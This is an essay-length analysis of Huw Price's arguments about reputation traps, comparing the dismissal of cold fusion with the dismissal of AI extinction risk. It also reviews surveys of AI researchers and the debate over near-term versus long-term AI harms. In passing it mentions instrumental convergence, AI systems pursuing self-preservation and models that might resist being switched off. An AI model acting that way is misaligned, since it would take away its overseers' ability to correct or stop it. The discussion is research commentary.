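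Some of Price's opponents came from Silicon Valley's rationalist community, a group devoted to improving its members' reasoning. Rationalists had taken AI catastrophe seriously long before it was respectable to do so, so fear for their reputations probably doesn't explain their attitude to cold fusion. When Price offered to introduce them to researchers nearby, they showed no interest, which he saw as a lack of humility. They may simply have thought the chance of learning anything was too small to justify a meeting.

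### Whether the dismissal was reckless

The biologist Jerry Coyne attacked the *Aeon* essay soon after it appeared, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that scientists had rushed to replicate the cold fusion result and had failed often enough to settle the matter, especially as nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. He thought there was also an "anti-reputation trap", because the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. Price had mentioned Galileo, and Coyne replied that genuine cranks vastly outnumber neglected Galileos. He also suspected that the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which had funded Price's work, liked to see the scientific establishment humbled.

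The remark about funding has no bearing on the evidence. The point about the Nobel Prize is better, but everyone who tries to make cold fusion work risks their reputation for a prize that only success could bring. Already having a Nobel Prize did little to protect the physicist Julian Schwinger, who resigned from the American Physical Society after reviewers treated his paper on cold fusion with what he called contempt.

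In response to the failed replications, Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the early teams lacked a full description of the experiment. Fleischmann and Pons reportedly said they found excess heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, while a famous failed attempt at MIT tested just one. If those rates were right, a test of one electrode would miss a real effect 80–90% of the time, and a team would need between 14 and 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This was a fair reason to keep the question open in 1989, but believers can use it to explain away any failure, as the Department of Energy's panel observed at the time. It becomes less persuasive with each decade that passes without a reliable demonstration.

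In their 2026 paper, Messinger and colleagues accuse the early critics of three mistakes. They are nearly certain that the critics were reckless, think it highly probable that the critics dismissed some interesting science, and see a significant but hard-to-estimate probability that the critics dismissed an important technology. They call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased, and admit that some of them work in the field. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to an MIT team in the US government's programme, and both received support from the Anthropocene Institute, which organised a cold fusion conference in 2022. Their account of 1989 is well documented, but their confidence that there is new science to find needs support from people with less invested in the answer.

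Price replies to Coyne that scientists could have been reckless in dismissing cold fusion even if it isn't real, just as a reckless driver is still reckless if he gets home without hitting anyone. He is right that we should judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. But we call the driver reckless because we know roughly how often such driving kills people, and nobody has comparable figures for rejected ideas in physics. Whether the critics were reckless therefore depends on how likely cold fusion looked in 1989, which is what they and Price disagree about.

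The mockery is easier to criticise. In 1990 an editor at *Nature*, which Price accused in 2023 of recklessness about AI, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished off cold fusion sooner. Scientists can turn down a grant application without mocking the applicant, and mockery makes it harder for anyone to report later that the first verdict was wrong.

### Four recommendations

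Price makes four recommendations, which he intends for warnings of catastrophe as well as for cold fusion.

1. Make the cost of a wrong dismissal familiar to every scientist, with the help of a slogan. He suggested "High stakes/low bar", an early version of "Big bang, low bar".
2. Teach scientists how reputation traps work, so that they can ask whether their own reactions are reliable.
3. Discourage epistemic slurs, words such as "crank", "crackpot" and "pseudoscience" that express contempt for a view or the people who hold it.
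4. Practise humility, by leaving the door open to views that seem wrong and by paying attention to colleagues who are closer to the evidence.

One objection to the third is that scientists need strong words to separate good science from bad. Price replies that the police might also find their job easier if they could use violence freely. A reviewer can say, without calling anyone a crank, that nobody has replicated a result.

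The fourth is harder to follow than it sounds. The people closest to a disreputable subject are mostly those who believe in it, since the others have left or never joined. An outsider who examines the subject is a better guide. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent a sceptical physicist, Robert Duncan, to inspect a cold fusion laboratory in Israel, and he came back convinced that the excess heat was real. According to Messinger and colleagues, a prominent professor then phoned him angrily and refused to go through the data. Duncan later worked on cold fusion himself, so he no longer counts as an outsider.

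### From cold fusion to AI

The cold fusion case doesn't show how often reputation traps hide something real. Price chose it because he found it promising, and nobody has yet shown that the trap hid anything real there. Listing subjects that scientists once dismissed, regardless of how they turned out, and counting how many later proved sound would be more informative. In its own grant application, CSER conceded that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded.

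Cold fusion got its bad reputation largely because other people couldn't reproduce an experiment, whereas AI catastrophe got one from films and novels before anybody had tested anything. Its reputation was therefore even weaker evidence about whether the danger was real, and in this respect Price's argument is stronger for AI than for cold fusion. But an inventor could end the argument about cold fusion by selling a working boiler, while people who warn of extinction have no such demonstration to offer. We have to rely more on what experts think about AI, so it matters whether they feel free to tell us.

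Some AI researchers describe pressure of this kind, including the speaker at CSER's workshop. Another, who was already worried about extinction when deep learning took off in the early 2010s, recalls that colleagues at first openly mocked the subject, and by about 2016 would politely change it. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in the field, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. These accounts are good evidence that the subject had a bad reputation. But they come from people who spoke up anyway, and we can't infer from them how many others kept quiet.

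A researcher who never mentions AI catastrophe may be afraid of ridicule or may just think it won't happen, and only fear would be evidence of a reputation trap. Surveys ought to help distinguish the two, because filling in a questionnaire carries less risk of ridicule than speaking at a conference.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, or 10% on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face says she ignored her invitation to the survey and suspects that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

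A survey from University College London seems to point the other way. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers to answer a questionnaire, and they published the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 5.3% finished it. They analysed 4,260 responses and warn that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Of the 3,718 people who answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the same survey that researchers are mostly not concerned.

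That conclusion goes too far, because respondents could name only one main worry. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents. The two surveys are compatible because many researchers may see a real chance of catastrophe without putting it first.

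A smaller survey found this combination of views directly. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses, about 10%. Of these, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". The two figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These respondents apparently think the danger is exaggerated but still deserves attention, as it would under Price's low bar.

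Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A reputation trap would produce this ignorance by discouraging people from reading the literature, but so would ordinary lack of interest, since people seldom read about dangers they don't believe in.

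The evidence of disagreement is more direct. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't, which looks like a difference of opinion about the technology. None of the three surveys included a question about whether people had kept quiet for fear of what colleagues would think, so the claim that fear keeps researchers quiet still rests on personal testimony.

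The Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that researchers' public calm doesn't fit the odds they give in private, because people who really saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in their own work would sound much more alarmed. A commenter replies that a survey answer may not be a considered belief that the person would act on. If so, some researchers who seem to be silent out of fear are silent because they don't take their own estimates very seriously.

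### How far the taboo has lifted

By late 2026, fourteen years after CSER's launch, ridicule was keeping far fewer people quiet. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, with a public warning about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, with some putting them at 10%, 20% or far higher. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, had publicly given a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk.

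Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had once thought there were more pressing problems, went further on 8 October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. Anyone who stays may now have to explain to colleagues why they aren't more worried, while people who do worry still get called "doomers". Salaries and loyalties can also keep AI company employees quiet about a danger, even when worrying about it has become respectable.

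## How his emphasis moved between long-term and near-term risks

In 2012 and 2013, Price wrote about intelligence escaping the constraints of biology in this century or the next, and said very little about the harm AI was already doing. Once AI catastrophe became a respectable subject, critics began to complain that discussing it distracted from those present harms. Price replied in 2023 that we should deal with both. Between 2013 and 2023 he took charge of CFI, which had a much broader programme, and what he wrote and said in those years helps show whether his views broadened too.

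### CFI and the "Machinocene"

The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for CFI in 2015, and the announcements described the centre's focus differently. The University of Cambridge (2015) wrote that it would explore AI's opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". *Pioneering intelligent futures* (Trinity College, Cambridge) and *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) mention only long-term impacts.

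When CFI opened in October 2016, its programme was closer to the university's description. Its first seven projects included one on regulating autonomous weapons and another on trust and transparency, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Maggie Boden, a pioneer of AI research, warned at the launch about the dangers of using the limited systems of the time uncritically. Price spoke about the long term, calling the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event".

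He made the same argument that year in *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, an essay for *Aeon*. He suggests that our grandchildren or their grandchildren may live in an era shaped more by machines than by people. He observes that most current discussion is about safety and relatively short-term effects, such as those on jobs, and says these questions are important but not the only ones. He borrows Tallinn's example of humanity setting off into space in a fleet of giant ships. The passengers need food, housing and ships they can control, but somebody also has to work out where the fleet is going.

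CFI later grew to ten projects. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price lists work on aligning AI with human values, on making machine learning fair and understandable, on AI and democracy, and on the stories people tell about AI. Even CSER did some near-term work. In 2018 it published a report with Oxford researchers on malicious uses of AI, and its staff contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, written to demonstrate CSER's influence, links the report to OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some results.

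### What he said about present harms

Price gave an interview to the journalist Richard Sergay, apparently in late 2017, since he mentioned that London's authorities had just acted against Uber. He approved of that "nudge" and thought technology companies needed more of them. He also mentioned a recent claim that smartphones had cost us a generation of children, but said only that we "might want to tweak a bit" there. Overall, he thought people had liked the results of enhancing themselves with technology.

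Price was much more worried about the long term. He thought AI was "nowhere near" general intelligence, but when Sergay asked which risk kept him up at night, he chose AI and said it worried him most for his grandchildren. He put the existential risk from AI this century "somewhere in the range of naught to 10 percent", adding that this was a rough guess by a philosopher who had talked to people who knew more. He has given few other figures. The range is not very informative because it starts at zero, but its upper end is far above the 1 in 10 million that he later suggested as an acceptable limit.

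Present harms have a bigger part in *Living with artificial intelligence*, an article Price wrote with his CFI colleague Vold in February 2018. They describe two problems with handing power to superintelligent machines. We have to tell the machines what to aim for when we disagree about it ourselves, and if we succeed, we may lose some of our freedom to machines that behave better than we do. They say both problems are "already on our doorsteps". An AI that allocates health care might discriminate against some patients if its designers specify its goals badly, and even a fair one would take decisions away from senior doctors. Price and Vold treat these present harms as small versions of future ones rather than as a subject in their own right.

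According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Price joined the first board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, in January 2019. He presumably thought its work worthwhile, but we can't infer from his board membership how important he thought it was compared with work on extinction risk.

### The reply to *Nature* in three versions

In their July 2023 preprint, Price and Connelly accuse *Nature*'s editorial of irresponsibility, but first they complain that the critics assume, "absurdly", that people can't worry about two things at once. They give two examples of how near-term and long-term risks connect. If algorithms that addict people to their devices are contributing to a mental health crisis, it will be harder to deal with every other threat. And people who follow the latest developments in AI may notice near-term dangers that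 others miss, such as the use of language models to help make weapons of mass destruction.

Price and his co-authors wanted governance to deal with long-term risks "as well", as the title of their October letter to *Nature* indicates. Price's solo version, dated 19 October, drops the letter's two examples and takes up a harder objection, that time and money are finite. He concedes this and accepts that "choices need to be made", but thinks that this too favours a joined-up approach, because such an approach reduces "the risk of inefficient specialisation". He also says that ignoring either near-term or long-term risks would be a self-imposed handicap.

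Another reason he gives is path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to limit later ones. He takes it from *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by his Cambridge colleagues Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who think it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. For example, a country that lets inspectors examine the AI its hospitals use will already have trained inspectors and a legal right of access when more dangerous systems arrive. But path dependence is also a reason to avoid bad early rules, including rules for hypothetical machines.

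*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports the argument that present harms weaken us. It proposes several ways today's AI could worsen other existential risks without becoming a superintelligence. It is a position paper and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody yet knows whether reducing smartphone addiction would noticeably improve our chances of survival.

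Price's point about specialisation is the weakest of his reasons. Some work does address both near-term and long-term risks, such as detecting when a model manipulates people. Elsewhere specialisation is efficient, because someone who checks facial recognition systems for racial bias needs different data and legal knowledge from someone who studies whether a model will resist being switched off. Price gives no example of effort wasted because of the division.

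### Whether he changed his mind

Price hasn't described any change in his views, and judging by what he published, he probably didn't change his mind much. In 2016 he told people who were busy with short-term effects that there were other things to think about, and in 2023 he told *Nature* much the same. Both times he accepted that the short-term problems were important, then spent most of the piece on the long term. His programme changed more than his opinions did, because CFI had four partner universities and researchers from many disciplines, and its list of projects reflects their interests as well as his.

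His argument did develop in one respect. He doesn't connect present harms with later catastrophes in the 2013 essay, but he does in the article with Vold and the 2023 preprint. The preprint cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh where it makes this connection, so he may have got the idea from them.

Price appears to have said nothing publicly about AI in 2025 or 2026, though he was still writing about cold fusion, so we don't know whether recent events have changed his view of which risks are near-term.

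### The case for putting present harms first

Some of Price's opponents think the danger is fanciful. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" presented as science and wanted to concentrate on risks that are "real and here now". Price had complained about this kind of dismissal since 2012. Critics who accept that AI could conceivably cause extinction are harder to answer.

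In 2023, four AI researchers, including a vice president at Google, made the fullest case that treating extinction as a global priority would "necessarily" divert resources from work on AI's existing harms. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws each year, that academics can't study everything, and that funding is limited. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can crowd out duller ones. Researchers have already documented the harm from biased decision-making systems and facial recognition, and have proposed remedies for some of it.

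They add that rules for one kind of risk can interfere with rules for the other. Restricting the open release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make it harder to inspect companies' models or prevent monopolies. This is a better objection than the general one about attention, because a legislator may have to choose between them. Price's advice to deal with both kinds of risk doesn't settle which should take priority.

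Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids, on which we spend relatively little because a strike is unlikely. But astronomers do track asteroids, and Price's rule recommends this kind of cheap search for an unlikely danger. The disagreement is narrower than the title of their article suggests, because they say research on existential risk should continue and deny only that it belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Price asks for an inclusive research community and never says what share of its money should go to research on extinction risk.

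*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenges the industry leaders who signed the statement on extinction in May of that year. It argues that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. A signatory could consistently reply that the danger was still some years off, but would then be conceding that other problems were more urgent in 2023.

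*Nature*'s editors also suspected that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it caused the surge of investment, since ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the greater worry about extinction. They accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but this doesn't show that talk of extinction gave those executives their influence.

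*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises the further objection that wealthy countries can worry about future suffering while remaining ignorant of suffering that is already happening, and gives online misinformation in Kenya as an example. Price told Sergay that everybody should be involved in thinking about where AI is going, because it will affect everybody, but his examples of present harm came mostly from rich countries.

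### What the experiments can show

The claim that doomsday talk distracts people from present harms is partly testable. In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The June study covered all three.

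The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
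| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the February increase is clearly significant after correction for the number of tests. The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The larger June study didn't reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely.

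This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and no evidence about the effect on funding or lawmaking. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Emma Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

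A better test of the critics' claim would compare grants, hearings and legislation before and after the wave of concern in 2023. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, international conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on AI safety, and policymakers then moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris. This shows that summit agendas can shift, but we would need to know whether people with present complaints lost anything in 2023, or gained anything in 2025, before calling the earlier focus a distraction.

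### What is left of the line

The 2023 preprint contains the remark that AGI "is not launching tomorrow", and Price kept it in the version published in May 2024. With it he conceded that his *Challenger* comparison was imperfect, because the link between AI experts and the technology they feared was "not nearly so direct".

Price's comparison with *Challenger* was better by late 2026 than when he made it. General-purpose models were far more capable, and some of the people giving the warnings, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, work for companies that build them. The systems they fear would probably be successors to these models. Boisjoly was still closer to his subject, because the seals he worried about were already in use, whereas Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

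The terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up when a harm happens with how bad it is. The two groups of problems now differ more clearly in severity and evidence than in timing. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covers only the next ten years, while biased software could still be treating people unfairly in 2040. Harm to people from biased systems is documented, but the case for taking extinction seriously still rests on argument and expert judgement.

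If today's models are early versions of the dangerous ones, critics can no longer say that all rules about losing control of AI are for imaginary machines, but they can still say that such rules don't help someone unfairly refused a loan by a computer, and that both problems need money and parliamentary time.

Price had already advised Sergay against drawing a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks, because researchers studying either kind face very similar questions. But he didn't want extinction treated as just another catastrophe. He cited the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a disease killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 98% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. So he wanted CSER to remain a "red team" that considered the worst case, even if most researchers worked on something else.
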